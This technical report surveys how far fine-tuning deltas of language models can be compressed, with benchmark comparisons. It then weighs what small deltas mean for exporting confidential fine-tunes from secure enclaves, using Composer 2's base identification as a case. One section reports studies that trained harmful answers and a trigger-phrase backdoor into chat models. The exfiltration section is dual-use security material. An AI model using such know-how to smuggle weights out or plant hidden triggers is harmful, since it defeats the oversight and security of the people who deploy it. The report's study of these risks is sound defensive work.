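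Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went further with a method called TinyLoRA, which builds R out of fixed random tables:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

Each P is an r × r table of random numbers that can be regenerated from a seed, and r is 2 in the main experiments. Training adjusts only the v's, which are plain numbers, and u is the number of v's. Several matrices can share the same v's. If groups of 16 matrices share one number, 196 matrices need 13 numbers, which is probably where the paper's title comes from. If all 196 share one, the whole fine-tune is a single number, and raising it shifts every matrix along a fixed direction.

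*How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) tested TinyLoRA on ten models and found that the same stored numbers can produce a different model on a different type of GPU. This happens because SVD doesn't determine the sign of a pattern, since flipping its column and its row together leaves the product unchanged. Different types of GPU often gave opposite signs, typically for 7% to 15% of the patterns. The sender and receiver can agree on a rule for the signs in advance. Otherwise, the file needs one more bit per pattern, or 49 bytes for two patterns in each of 196 matrices.

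### Thirteen numbers and three baselines

Morris and colleagues used RL to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model, on the 7,500 training problems of GSM8K. When they trained only 13 numbers, the model scored 91% on the test. At 16 bits each, those numbers take up 26 bytes, or about 0.00000003 bits per model parameter. When they trained 120 numbers, the model scored 95%, which they report is 95% of the improvement from full training.

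It is unclear how much those 26 bytes improved the model because the paper gives two scores for it before training, 76% in the text and 88.2% in the main table. Kulkarni and colleagues measured the same model, also before training, at 91.7%.

| Untrained GSM8K score | Where the score appears | Gain with 13 numbers | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76% | Morris and colleagues, text | 15 points | 75% |
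| 88.2% | Morris and colleagues, table | 2.8 points | 36% |
| 91.7% | Kulkarni and colleagues | none | none |

The retention figures are based on the assumption that full training reaches 96%, which follows from the figures for 120 numbers. Different test set-ups may explain part of the disagreement. For example, a strict marking program can fail a correct answer because of its format, and a model can learn the right format quickly. Learning the format might account for the 76%, which the paper doesn't explain.

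The 88.2% is probably a different model's score. Morris and colleagues took the table's scores for no training and for full training from SimpleRL-Zoo, an earlier study of RL on base models (models without chat training). Kulkarni and colleagues measured 88.0% for plain Qwen2.5-7B, almost the same as the table's figure.

This matters for the paper's other main result, from a second experiment in which the team trained on 8,523 harder problems and tested on GSM8K, MATH-500, AIME and three other mathematics tests. The average score is 40.3 without training, 53.2 with 196 trained numbers and 55.2 with full training, so 196 numbers (392 bytes) seem to keep 87% of the gain. But Kulkarni and colleagues report scores for the untrained models that average about 40.5 for plain Qwen2.5-7B and 51.4 for the chat version. If the chat version is the right starting point, 196 numbers added about two points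 instead of 13, and the model with 13 trained numbers, at 50.1, was no better than the untrained one. When Kulkarni and colleagues trained the chat model themselves with up to 16 numbers, its GSM8K score rose by at most 0.4 points.

The table's results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, don't seem to have this problem:

| Trained numbers | File at 16 bits each | Average of six tests | Retention |
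|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 37.2 | 0% |
| 196 | 392 bytes | 43.7 | 29% |
| 392 | 784 bytes | 52.8 | 70% |
| 100,352 | 201 kB | 55.0 | 80% |
| All 7.6 billion | 15.2 GB | 59.5 | 100% |

So a file smaller than a kilobyte can preserve most of a real gain, though 26 bytes would be far too few for this model.

### What the few numbers change

A model can choose each token at random according to its probabilities, or always take the most likely one, which is called greedy decoding. Kulkarni and colleagues tested both. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 64.9 on GSM8K with random sampling and 88.0 with greedy decoding. RL with 16 trained numbers raised the sampled score by 12.7 points but the greedy score by only 0.5. On this test, then, the adapter mostly made the model more reliable. Switching the untrained model from sampling to greedy decoding, which requires no file, raised its score by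 23.1 points.

Fine-tuning had more to teach the model on the harder problems of MATH-500. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 43.5 with sampling and 64.0 with greedy decoding. Training 256 numbers raised the sampled score to 60.4, still below the original greedy score. A rank-32 LoRA adapter with 81 million numbers raised the sampled score to 72.0, above the original greedy score, so the larger adapter had done more than make the model's answers more reliable.

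Training just two numbers raised the GSM8K score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, from 41.5 to 68.8 with greedy decoding. Part of the gain came from stopping a fault in which the model repeated itself until it reached the length limit.

Morris and colleagues similarly suggest that their results may arise because the model already has the knowledge it needs and only has to change its style, for instance by giving longer answers. They add that the findings may not apply to fields such as science or creative writing.

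### Which models respond

In their experiments, larger models needed fewer trained numbers to reach 95% of their best performance, and the smallest updates helped only the larger models. They suggest that models with trillions of parameters may be trainable for many tasks with a handful of numbers, but this is an extrapolation from models with at most about 8 billion parameters.

The model family matters at least as much. Qwen models needed roughly a tenth as many trained numbers as Llama models for the same performance. With 100 trained numbers, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 74% on GSM8K, and the Llama model of the same size scored 60%. With fewer than five, Llama barely improved. One possible reason is that Qwen's original training included similar problems.

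Kulkarni and colleagues found the same divide. Training up to four numbers changed the GSM8K and MATH-500 scores of Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B by at most 1.9 points. Llama and Mistral had much room to improve, since rank-32 LoRA adapters raised their greedy GSM8K scores by about 19 points each. Results for Qwen are therefore a poor guide to how small an update to another model can be.

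### How much a right-or-wrong reward can teach

Supervised fine-tuning did much worse than RL at these sizes. Training on GSM8K's written solutions brought the chat model to 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120. Both scores are above the 76% baseline but below the other two baselines. Overall, supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match RL.

Morris and colleagues explain the difference by the amount of useful information in the training signal. In their RL runs, a program marks four of the model's answers to each problem right or wrong. The answers come from the model itself, so only the marks tell it anything new about the task, and a mark contains at most one bit. Over the whole GSM8K run, that gives

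7,500 problems × 4 answers × 3 passes = 90,000 bits

or about 11 kB. The true figure is lower, because a mark that is easy to predict contains less than a bit. If 91% of answers are right, the average is 0.44 bits, which brings the total down to about 5 kB. Written solutions, by contrast, contain wording and layout as well as method. SFT has no way of telling which parts matter, so a small adapter wastes its capacity on the rest.

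The 11 kB limit also applies to full fine-tuning. If someone repeats the training with the same base model, problems, software and random seeds, the model writes the same first answers. Giving those answers the same marks produces the same weight updates, which lead to the same later answers. A list of the marks is therefore enough to rebuild the fine-tune exactly, even if training changed all 7.6 billion weights.

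However, this limit on how much a model can learn from the marks doesn't provide a practical way to compress a finished model. The receiver would have to repeat the entire training run, and GPUs often don't reproduce a calculation to the last digit. If the problems are secret, the file has to include them as well. The methods in the earlier sections can't recover the marks from the finished weights. The limit also grows with the number of answers marked. It is 26 kB for the run on 8,523 harder problems, with eight answers each and three passes, and would be 125 MB for a run that marks a billion answers.

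The argument also doesn't explain why a few dozen bytes should be enough, since 11 kB is more than 400 times 26 bytes. A method from Kulkarni and colleagues comes closer. It tries different values for the trained numbers, without using gradients, and counts how many of 256 problems the model solves with each. A run makes about 500 such trials, and each count contains at most about 8 bits, so all the information the search gets from the counts fits in about 500 bytes. With up to four trained numbers, the method still matched or beat RL on most of the models.

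### Under a kilobyte with every bit counted

A count of trained numbers can leave out parts of the file, just as some compression ratios do. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, had to count every bit, because they wanted a mathematical guarantee that a fine-tuned model also works on new problems, and the guarantee depends on the size of the update. Leaving out some smaller terms, it has the form

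accuracy on new problems ≥ accuracy on training problems − √(C · ln 2 / 2m)

C is the size of the update in bits and m is the number of training problems. The reasoning is that a short file can't hold the answers to a long list of problems, so a model that does well on the list must have learned something more general. The guarantee applies only if the new problems come from the same source as the training problems. For 456,285 mathematics problems and an update of 7,726 bits, the square root is about 0.077, or 7.7 percentage points. For a 1 MB update, it would be well over 100 points, which would make the guarantee worthless.

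To make C small, the team first trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter for Qwen3.5-4B with RL. They then used this model as a teacher for a TinyLoRA student. The student wrote its own answers, and training moved its probabilities for each next token towards the teacher's. It had 16 trained numbers for each of 249 matrices, or 3,984 in total, and the team rounded each to one of five values. The complete files, including the list of the five values, came to 428 bytes for programming, 464 for general knowledge, 966 for mathematics and 998 for database queries. The recipient generates everything else from the base model and a fixed seed. (If the two sides couldn't agree on the signs of the patterns, recording them would add up to 498 bytes.)

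The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy. These percentages are shares of the total score, so retention of the gain from fine-tuning may be lower. The gain on database queries was clearly large, from an average of 0.04 for the base model to 0.64 for the student, on a scale where a malformed query scores −1, a wrong one 0 and a correct one 1. Some of that gain may again come from learning the required format, but the results still extend the evidence beyond mathematics.

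The distillation results also cast some doubt on the explanation for SFT's poor results. A teacher's probabilities contain far more information than a right-or-wrong mark, yet in mathematics the students earned about 10% more reward during training than TinyLoRA adapters trained directly with RL. The amount of information may matter less than who writes the answers. In both RL and this kind of distillation, the model learns from its own answers, while GSM8K's solutions come from someone else. In the sparsity experiments, SFT on a model's own correct answers changed few weights, and it might also do better at these sizes. Morris and colleagues mention this possibility but don't test it.

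### Why an existing delta doesn't shrink this far

The fact that a tiny update works doesn't mean an existing delta can be compressed to the same size. Thirteen random directions in a space of 7.6 billion dimensions capture, on average, less than two billionths of the squared size of any given delta. TinyLoRA's directions are not completely random, since they follow the strongest patterns of the base weights, but an existing delta will still lie almost entirely outside them. Training succeeds, as it does with LoRA, because any update that improves the score will do, even if it looks nothing like the existing delta.

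Distillation can avoid this because it copies the fine-tune's behaviour and ignores its weights. Zhu, Alur and Kang trained each student for 200 steps on two data-centre GPUs and needed access to the teacher throughout. Their teachers were LoRA adapters for a 4-billion-parameter model, each trained for 200 steps in one field. They note that nobody has shown the same degree of compression for much larger models without a loss of performance.

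The amount of new information a model learns in fine-tuning also limits how far its weight changes can be compressed. If a company trains a model on confidential documents until it can recite them, any file that restores this ability must be at least as large as the documents after the best possible compression using the base model. A 428-byte file can make a model better at using what it already knows, but it can hold only a few sentences of new facts.

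## Why heavily trained fine-tunes compress less well

Many of the results so far come from models of 2023 and 2024, in which fine-tuning changed the weights only slightly. Li and colleagues found that the average change was below 0.0008 in most of these models, but 0.002 to 0.004 in newer ones, such as Alibaba's Qwen3 and the small reasoning models that DeepSeek trained on answers from its large model R1. On the newer models, established compression methods lost much more of what fine-tuning had added.

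### More training data makes the changes larger

To isolate the effect of training, Li and colleagues fine-tuned one base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on four amounts of data from the same collection of mathematics problems.

| Training examples | Average change | Average singular value | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.00049 | 0.018 | 8.93 bits |
| 300,000 | 0.00105 | 0.055 | 9.35 bits |
| 5 million | 0.00149 | 0.097 | 9.62 bits |
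| 14 million | 0.00215 | 0.127 | 9.84 bits |

The average weight change grew 4.4-fold when the amount of fine-tuning data grew 140-fold. Tripling the data from 100,000 examples more than doubled the average change, while the next 17-fold increase in data added only 42%. As the changes grew, the compressed models' scores fell significantly.

The entropy figures are harder to interpret. At a fixed precision, making a bell curve 4.4 times as wide adds log₂ 4.4, or about 2.1, bits of entropy. The measured increase is 0.9 bits, and the paper doesn't give the precision used.

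### Does the size of a delta matter in itself?

Li and colleagues attribute the losses to absolute error, which grows with the size of the changes. If every change becomes c times as large, the squared error of a one-bit or low-rank delta and the squared size of the delta both become c² times as large, so the share lost stays the same. A one-bit delta of normally distributed changes loses 36% of the squared size whether the average change is 0.0005 or 0.002. Absolute error therefore doesn't explain by itself why a larger delta should keep less of its gain.

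Absolute error may still matter because the errors are added to the base weights, which the model uses for everything else. If the base weights have a standard deviation of 0.02, the error of a one-bit delta is about 2% of a typical weight for the smallest delta in the table and about 8% for the largest.

The earlier formula for the change in loss, Σ eᵢgᵢ, holds only for small errors. For larger ones the next term also counts:

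½ Σ hᵢⱼeᵢeⱼ

Here hᵢⱼ is the rate at which the gradient of weight i changes as weight j moves. Training ends near the bottom of a valley in the loss, where a large enough step in almost any direction increases the loss, so the quadratic term is mostly positive and random errors can't cancel it out. This term grows with the square of the errors, so errors 4.4 times as large make it about 19 times as large, and the gain from fine-tuning is unlikely to grow that fast.

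*Breaking the Compression Ceiling* provides some evidence for this. It dropped the same share of changes from eight fine-tunes of an image-recognition model, which gives each the same expected relative error. The fine-tunes whose deltas had a larger sum of singular values needed a smaller multiplier for the surviving changes, and their accuracy fell more steeply when the multiplier was wrong. Both effects were stronger at a drop rate of 99% than at 90%. However, the eight models had also learned different tasks, which may account for some of the differences.

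Xiong and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models. They measured the norm of each delta matrix, which is the square root of the sum of its squared changes. The median norm was 4.0 for a 7-billion-parameter programming model and 26.1 for the R1 distillation of the same size. With a one-bit delta, the programming model kept 76% of its gain on HumanEval, but the distilled model scored 1.4 on MATH-500, below the base model's 70.6.

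Heavier training also seems to change a delta's structure, not just its size. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the average singular value grew sevenfold while the average weight change grew 4.4-fold. If the delta had only become larger, both would have grown by the same factor. One possible cause is that some changes became much larger than the rest, so one-bit compression would lose a larger share of the delta. Another is that the changes spread over more patterns, so low-rank compression would lose a larger share. Biderman and colleagues found that the number of important patterns grew during training. Relative error may therefore have risen along with absolute error, but Li and colleagues ran no experiment that separates the two.

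### How badly the earlier methods fail

Li and colleagues ran twelve tests on five newer models, including the vision-language model Qwen2-VL and two Qwen3 chat models. The table gives the average share of the gain over the base that each method lost. (For the vision-language model, the team seems to have counted the base's score as zero.)

| Method | Nominal bits per parameter | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
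| BitDelta | 1 | 56% |
| Low-rank | 1 | 59% |
| Low-rank | 2 | 36% |
| Random pruning | 2 | 86% |
| Magnitude pruning | 2 | 53% |
| WANDA | 2 | 52% |
| *Delta-CoMe* (mixed precision) | 2 | 14% |

The paper's main comparison uses one bit for BitDelta and two for the other methods. At one bit, low-rank deltas did slightly worse than BitDelta. The two-bit figure for the pruned deltas leaves out the positions of the kept changes, which would bring it to about 2.5 bits.

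BitDelta probably had a second disadvantage. Its scores are identical to those the paper reports elsewhere for a plain one-bit delta, so the team seems to have left out scale distillation, which had helped BitDelta a great deal on the older chat models.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B is the most striking failure. With a one-bit delta, its MATH score fell from 92.25 to 20.95, less than a third of its base model's 64.15. Its AIME score fell from 61.67 to zero.

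Xiong and colleagues' one-bit delta of the same model did much better, keeping 58% of the gain on MATH-500. They may have adjusted the scales, and they tested with a limit of 8,192 tokens per answer instead of 20,000. Their one-bit delta of the 7-billion-parameter distillation still collapsed, so one team's set-up alone doesn't explain such failures.

Magnitude pruning avoided this problem, scoring 76.35 on MATH with the 14-billion-parameter model, well above the base. It did so even though it should lose about half the squared size of a normally distributed delta, more than a one-bit delta loses. Pruning leaves each weight at either its base value or its fine-tuned value, whereas one-bit and low-rank deltas move weights to values that neither model had. That may be why both fell below the base here (the low-rank delta scored 53.90).

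### Adding a low-rank correction to the signs

The remedy that Li and colleagues propose, D-QRELO, combines two of the earlier methods. The software first stores the signs of the changes and one scale per matrix. It subtracts this rough copy from the delta and applies SVD to the remainder:

R = Δ − α · Sign(Δ)

Δ̂ = α · Sign(Δ) + (the r strongest patterns of R)

In the small worked example, the remainder has rows −1, +2, +3 and 0, −2, −2, with a squared size of 22. Its strongest pattern accounts for all but 0.56 of that. At two bits per parameter, one bit stores the signs and the other stores 128 patterns for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. The method can't go below one bit per parameter, but it needs no training or sample text. It also compresses the embedding table and output layer, so the file for an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 2 GB.

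On the same twelve tests, the average loss was 6%. This improvement is surprisingly large, because if the remainder were pure noise, its 128 strongest patterns would hold only about a tenth of its squared size. The signs must therefore leave a lot of structure in the remainder, perhaps whole rows or columns whose changes are much larger than the single scale allows.

The order of the steps matters less than combining them. When the team stored the strongest patterns first and then the signs of the remainder, the loss was 9%. They did not try a second pass of signs, which would also take two bits. The comparison with *Delta-CoMe* is not quite fair, since its published recipe covers only one bit per parameter and the team must have extended it.

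Some losses were larger than the 6% average. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, the two Qwen3 models lost 27% and 23% of their gains. The larger model offset this loss in the average by scoring higher than the uncompressed fine-tune on a test of general knowledge. Three R1 distillations, which are not part of the average, also gave mixed results. All compressed versions in the next table use a nominal two bits per parameter. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

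| Fine-tune and test | Base | Fine-tune | *Delta-CoMe* | D-QRELO | Retention, *Delta-CoMe* | Retention, D-QRELO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 distillation, Llama 8B, MATH | 2.60 | 89.55 | 45.40 | 79.05 | 49% | 88% |
| R1 distillation, Llama 8B, AIME | 0 | 44.17 | 5.83 | 23.83 | 13% | 54% |
| R1 distillation, Llama 8B, GPQA | 20.13 | 45.20 | 30.18 | 35.98 | 40% | 63% |
| R1 distillation, Qwen 14B, MATH | 64.15 | 92.25 | 87.70 | 91.40 | 84% | 97% |
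| R1 distillation, Qwen 14B, AIME | 6.67 | 61.67 | 47.00 | 57.50 | 73% | 92% |
| R1 distillation, Qwen 32B, AIME | 8.33 | 67.50 | 53.33 | 62.50 | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, LiveCodeBench | 10.00 | 30.40 | 23.13 | 24.91 | 64% | 73% |

The distilled Llama model does worst. One likely reason is that its base could do almost no competition mathematics, so nearly all of that ability has to come from the delta. The Qwen bases, by contrast, already solved more than 60% of the MATH problems.

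Xiong and colleagues used their own mixed-precision method to test different file sizes for the 7-billion-parameter R1 distillation. The base model scored 70.6 on MATH-500 and 16.7 on AIME, and the fine-tune scored 86.0 and 40.0.

| Bits per parameter | MATH-500 | Retention | AIME | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86.4 | 103% | 36.7 | 86% |
| 2 | 85.8 | 99% | 33.3 | 71% |
| 1 | 83.2 | 82% | 33.3 | 71% |
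| 0.5 | 76.8 | 40% | 26.7 | 43% |

AIME scores change by only one or two problems at each step, but the results on MATH-500 are clear enough. At half a bit per parameter, the distilled model kept 40% of its gain, whereas a 13-billion-parameter WizardMath model, compressed to the same number of bits per parameter with a different method, kept all of its gain on GSM8K. A good copy of the distilled model needs about two bits per parameter, or 1.75 GB for 7 billion parameters.

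Full fine-tuning followed by compression again beat a trained adapter. Li and colleagues trained a rank-512 LoRA adapter on the same mathematics data. Stored as 16-bit numbers, it was about the size of the D-QRELO file. Averaged over GSM8K and MATH, the base scored 4.03, the adapter 62.09, the compressed fine-tune 71.12 and the original fine-tune 75.07. The adapter therefore achieved 82% of the original fine-tune's gain over the base, and the compressed fine-tune kept 94%. The adapter might have done better with other settings, since its scale factor was half the usual recommendation. It could probably also have been compressed without much loss, like the adapter that Xiong and colleagues shrank to a quarter of its size.

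### Hard problems and sensitive layers

Compression hurts performance more on harder problems. The distilled Llama model kept 88% of its gain on MATH but only 54% on AIME, and within MATH it generally kept less of its gain at harder levels. The Qwen distillations kept much more of their gains. Li and colleagues suggest that hard tasks depend on finer details in the delta. Harder problems also need longer solutions, which may explain much of the effect. If compression spoils one step in a hundred, a ten-step solution still succeeds 90% of the time, but a sixty-step solution succeeds only 55% of the time.

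Li and colleagues also compressed one quarter of the layers at a time and left the rest intact. Compressing the first quarter usually did the most damage, especially in the distilled Llama model, while compressing the last quarter often did very little. An error in an early layer passes through every later layer and can grow on the way, so it can do more damage than a larger error in a late layer. In a Qwen mathematics model, Xiong and colleagues found that a one-bit delta's average error in a layer's output was about 35 times larger in the last ten layers than in the middle ones.

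A similar experiment compared types of weights. The feed-forward matrices, which hold most of the parameters, caused the largest total loss, roughly in proportion to their size. The normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing from one part of the model to the next, caused by far the largest loss per parameter. Storing all the normalisation weights at 16 bits easily avoids this loss, and takes about 0.5 MB for the 266,240 in Llama 3.1 8B.

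### Behaviours that a one-bit delta loses

Even a lightly trained fine-tune can lose specific behaviours when compressed. In *Quantized Delta Weight Is Safety Keeper*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2024) took chat models that normally refuse dangerous requests and fine-tuned them on 100 examples of harmful answers. They then used BitDelta to compress the difference between the fine-tuned and original chat models, which contained only the effects of the harmful training. GPT-4 rated the answers to 100 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5.

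Llama 2-7B Chat's average score was 1.10 before the harmful training, 3.34 after it and 1.13 once the team had compressed the delta, so almost none of the training's effect remained. Compressing the whole fine-tuned model by two standard methods left the score almost unchanged, at 3.34 and 3.35. Mistral-7B was an exception. Its score rose from 2.87 to 4.68 after training and fell only to 4.20 after delta compression, so about 73% of the effect remained. The team attributes this to Mistral's safety depending on a fixed instruction at the start of the conversation, which fine-tuning can easily override.

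The team also taught the models to begin their answers with a fixed sentence whenever a request ended in a nonsense phrase. After three passes through the training data, Llama 2-7B did this in 95% of cases, but the compressed version did so in 9%. Compression lowered Mistral-7B's rate from 83% to 34%.

Useful abilities survived compression better, though not as well as Liu, Sun and colleagues suggest. After training on 2,000 ordinary instructions, Llama 2-7B's score on a trivia test rose from 48.2 to 63.9, and the compressed version scored 57.6. They count this as a loss of about 10%, but only 60% of the gain from training remained. In a test of the 13-billion-parameter model at 1 to 8 bits, two or three bits brought the trivia score close to normal while making the attacks only slightly more successful.

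These deltas came from very little training, so their size can't be the main problem. Part of the problem may be how BitDelta adjusts its scales. If the team used ordinary web text for this step, as in the original BitDelta work, the adjustment included no examples of the trigger phrase or of harmful requests. A compressed model can therefore do well on general tests and still lack a behaviour that appears only in rare situations.

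### Continued pretraining and long RL runs

Few tests isolate continued pretraining. In the pruning experiments described earlier, randomly dropping even 10% of the weight changes badly damaged a programming model and a mathematics model that had such training. There appear to be no published tests of one-bit or low-rank deltas on a model that had only continued pretraining. If larger changes are harder to compress, these methods would probably work poorly, because the average change in that mathematics model was eight times that of the Llama fine-tune with 14 million examples. Exact compression also gains little from unchanged weights, since *Sparsity Curse* found that only 2.3% of the weights stayed the same between Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The paper labels this step supervised fine-tuning, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B is itself a base model, so the step was more likely continued pretraining.

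There also appear to be no published tests of lossy compression on RL runs of several thousand steps. The closest evidence comes from Cai and colleagues, who found that a single pattern per matrix preserved most of an RL model's accuracy. The Qwen3 models that Li and colleagues tested may have been trained partly with RL, but their deltas combine every stage of training after the base model.

RL changes are small, which is a reason to expect them to compress well. *ISO* (2026) also reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model's singular values hardly moved in more than 3,000 RL updates, whereas the earlier supervised fine-tuning had shrunk them substantially. The part of the RL change that altered the singular values was only 3% as long as the whole change, but small random changes to matrices of the same dimensions would give about 1% to 3%. Stable singular values are little evidence that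 a delta will compress well, because it can rearrange a matrix's patterns in complicated ways without altering their strengths.

Merging experiments suggest that RL models could be more fragile than supervised ones. *Sparsity Curse* merged pairs of 7-billion-parameter models that shared a base, using averaging and several other standard methods. The merged supervised models scored higher on GSM8K than their parents' average, but the merged RL models scored lower. The two RL deltas were nearly perpendicular. If they were equally long, plain averaging would leave an error about 70% as long as either delta, not much more than the 60% error from one-bit compression. But averaging halves each delta, so the errors in a merged model are much less random than compression errors.

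## What small deltas mean for exports from a confidential fine-tune

A company that lets outside researchers into a secure enclave may think an export limit of 1 GB is safe, because its model fills 15 GB or even 2 TB. The argument that such a limit is too generous has four premises:

- The base is public, and outsiders know or can find out which model it is.
- The delta can shrink a great deal and still hold most of what fine-tuning added.
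- The permitted exports have room for a delta of that size.
- An approximate copy is worth having.

If any of these conditions is false, small deltas add little to the risk. After the model is trained, the only condition the company can directly change is how much data can be exported.

### How the base of Composer 2 became known

Cursor released its coding model Composer 2 in March 2026 without mentioning a base model. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, an outside developer found the base within hours. The model's internal name, visible in traffic from Cursor's software, contained "kimi-k2p5", which pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor soon confirmed it, and its co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss".

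The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits Moonshot's employees with the discovery. A congressional investigation supports the first account. Its November 2026 report, described in Constantin's *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (2026), found that the base became publicly known only after an outside developer identified it. In a statement of 20 March, reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and described the use of Kimi K2.5 as part of an authorised commercial partnership.

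Cursor has since been open about the base. Its technical report names Kimi K2.5, and its *Introducing Composer 2.5* says the next version started from the same checkpoint.

Other companies also build on public models. Constantin reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen, one of which handles about 80,000 conversations between guests and hosts a day. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that developers can adapt and rename a downloaded model without disclosing its origin, and that the resulting models are hard to trace.

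### Recognising a base from a model's answers

Researchers in the enclave can identify the base model without a leaked name by comparing the weights with those of candidate bases. People outside have only the fine-tuned model's answers, but these are often enough to identify the base.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether a model's answers are statistically closer to a candidate parent's answers than to those of unrelated models. On more than 600 Hugging Face models with up to 4 billion parameters, 90% to 95% of the matches it reported were correct, and it found 80% to 90% of the true matches.

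A newer test checks whether a model has inherited the base model's mistakes. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) selects multiple-choice questions that the base answers wrongly, with confidence, and consistently when the options are reordered, and to which an unrelated model rarely gives the same wrong answer. On 40 such questions for Qwen2.5-7B, the chat version matched the base's answer on 39, while the unrelated Qwen3-1.7B matched it on 10. On 40 random questions, the figures were 32 and 21.

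Across 770 pairs of models, the test detected 87.8% of the related pairs and wrongly linked 1% of the unrelated ones. It did slightly better in a second experiment that varied how the models were deployed. However, Zhang and colleagues assume that the provider does not try to defeat the test.

With 500 unrelated models to check, an error rate of 1% would produce about five false matches. The list of candidates is much shorter for a trillion-parameter model, because few developers have published anything that large. The test identifies only a model's family, but someone who can read the weights can identify the exact version by comparing them directly.

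The base model's developer can also check another model's behaviour against the order of the base's training data, which outsiders rarely know. If the behaviour reflects that order, the model probably descends from the base. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) bases this test on the fact that language models retain late training examples better than early ones.

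A company should therefore assume that its base model is known. Having no public base is safer, because the whole model is then secret. Cursor is moving in that direction by training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceX's AI division. It also told the congressional investigators that it plans to explore phasing out Chinese open models because of "geopolitical risk". CNBC first reported this plan, which has no timetable.

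### How well a heavily trained model would compress

Composer 2 is a hard case for compression because Cursor did much of its training. According to VentureBeat, Cursor vice-president Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of the total compute went into the base model and the rest into Cursor's training. The Decoder reports the figure as a quarter of the "pretraining", but it counts fine-tuning in the other three quarters, so Robinson probably meant all the compute. The figure is Cursor's own estimate.

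Training compute is a poor measure of how far the weights moved, because RL uses much of it to generate answers. Continued pretraining is a bigger obstacle to a small delta. Before RL began, Cursor trained Kimi K2.5 on code, then on longer texts, then briefly on example answers. The delta from the public base includes the changes from all of these stages, unlike the few gigabytes that Cursor sent after each RL step.

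No one appears to have published a measurement of Composer 2's whole delta. Heavily trained fine-tunes have needed about two bits per parameter for a good copy. At that rate, the delta for Composer 2's 1.04 trillion parameters would take up 260 GB. Continued pretraining may increase the size.

The saving is even smaller when compared with a low-precision copy of the whole model. During RL, Cursor ran the layers that hold most of the parameters in a format with 4-bit values and an 8-bit scale shared by every 16 values, or 4.5 bits per parameter. At that precision, the entire model takes about 585 GB and works without the base model. A two-bit delta would be only 2.25 times smaller.

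Cursor also added some layers that it trained from scratch. They have no counterpart in the base model, so a delta would have to include them whole. But they only help the model produce text faster, and a copy would work without them.

Lighter fine-tunes compress much better, some to an eighth of a bit per parameter, so the premise is well supported for those models.

### What an approximate copy is worth

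CursorBench, Cursor's internal test, consists of tasks from its engineers' real coding sessions. Kimi K2.5, the base model that anyone can download, scored 36.0 on it, and Composer 2 scored 61.3, so the delta adds 25.3 points. If a copy kept 40% of that gain, as a half-bit delta of one heavily trained model did on a mathematics test, it would score about 46, slightly better than the 44.2 of Cursor's previous model. A copy that kept 82% would score about 57, close to the 58.2 that Cursor measured for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The share kept on programming tasks could be quite different.

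The delta may be worth much less on public tests. Composer 2 scored 73.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual, a test of software repair in several programming languages. Its base scored 65.1 when Cursor ran the test and 73.0 when Moonshot did, so the gain is either 8.6 or 0.7 points.

The value of a copy also depends on who wants it. Most programmers would have little use for one, since Cursor sold access to Composer 2 for $0.50 per million input tokens. A rival might want a copy as a starting point for further training, and others might want to run the model without supervision. Cursor replaced the model within months, so the advantage of having a copy doesn't last long.

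Test scores are the wrong measure of a compressed delta for some fine-tunes. If a company trained its model on confidential documents, a copy that scores poorly could still do serious harm by reciting a few of them. If the secret is an unusual behaviour that appears only in rare situations, a one-bit delta may well lose it even if the copy scores well.

### How large the files are

The next table compares file sizes for Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7.6 billion parameters, and a model with a trillion parameters. The sizes include the positions of any changes kept and assume that the embedding table and output layer are also compressed. For Qwen2.5-7B, leaving both at 16 bits would add about 2 GB to a one-bit delta.

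| File | Bits per parameter (7.6 billion) | Qwen2.5-7B | 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model, BF16 | 16 | 15.2 GB | 2 TB |
| Whole model, 4-bit values with scales | 4.5 | 4.3 GB | 563 GB |
| Two-bit delta | 2 | 1.9 GB | 250 GB |
| One-bit delta | 1 | 0.95 GB | 125 GB |
| Rank-32 LoRA adapter | 0.17 | 162 MB | 41 GB, or 0.36 GB without the experts |
| Delta at an eighth of a bit | 0.125 | 119 MB | 15.6 GB |
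| Signs of 1% of the changes | 0.09 | 86 MB | 11.3 GB |
| One pattern per matrix | 0.005 | 5 MB | 1.3 GB |
| RL update trained to be tiny | almost 0 | under 1 kB | not tested |

In Qwen2.5-7B, each unit of rank adds 2.52 million numbers to an adapter, so a rank-32 adapter has 81 million. Storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16 would shrink the file to about 40 MB, probably with little loss of accuracy.

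For the larger model, the adapter sizes assume the shape of Kimi K2.5. Nearly all its layers each contain 384 small networks called experts, and only a few of them process any given token. An adapter that changes every expert takes 41 GB, while one that does not change the experts takes less than a hundredth of that.

The smaller files would not give a good copy of every fine-tune. Compressing the changes to an eighth of a bit per weight has worked for lightly trained models, and storing a single pattern per matrix has worked only for models trained with RL. No published test shows that the signs of 1% of the changes are enough for a 7-billion-parameter model. The adapter is an option only if the developer trained one.

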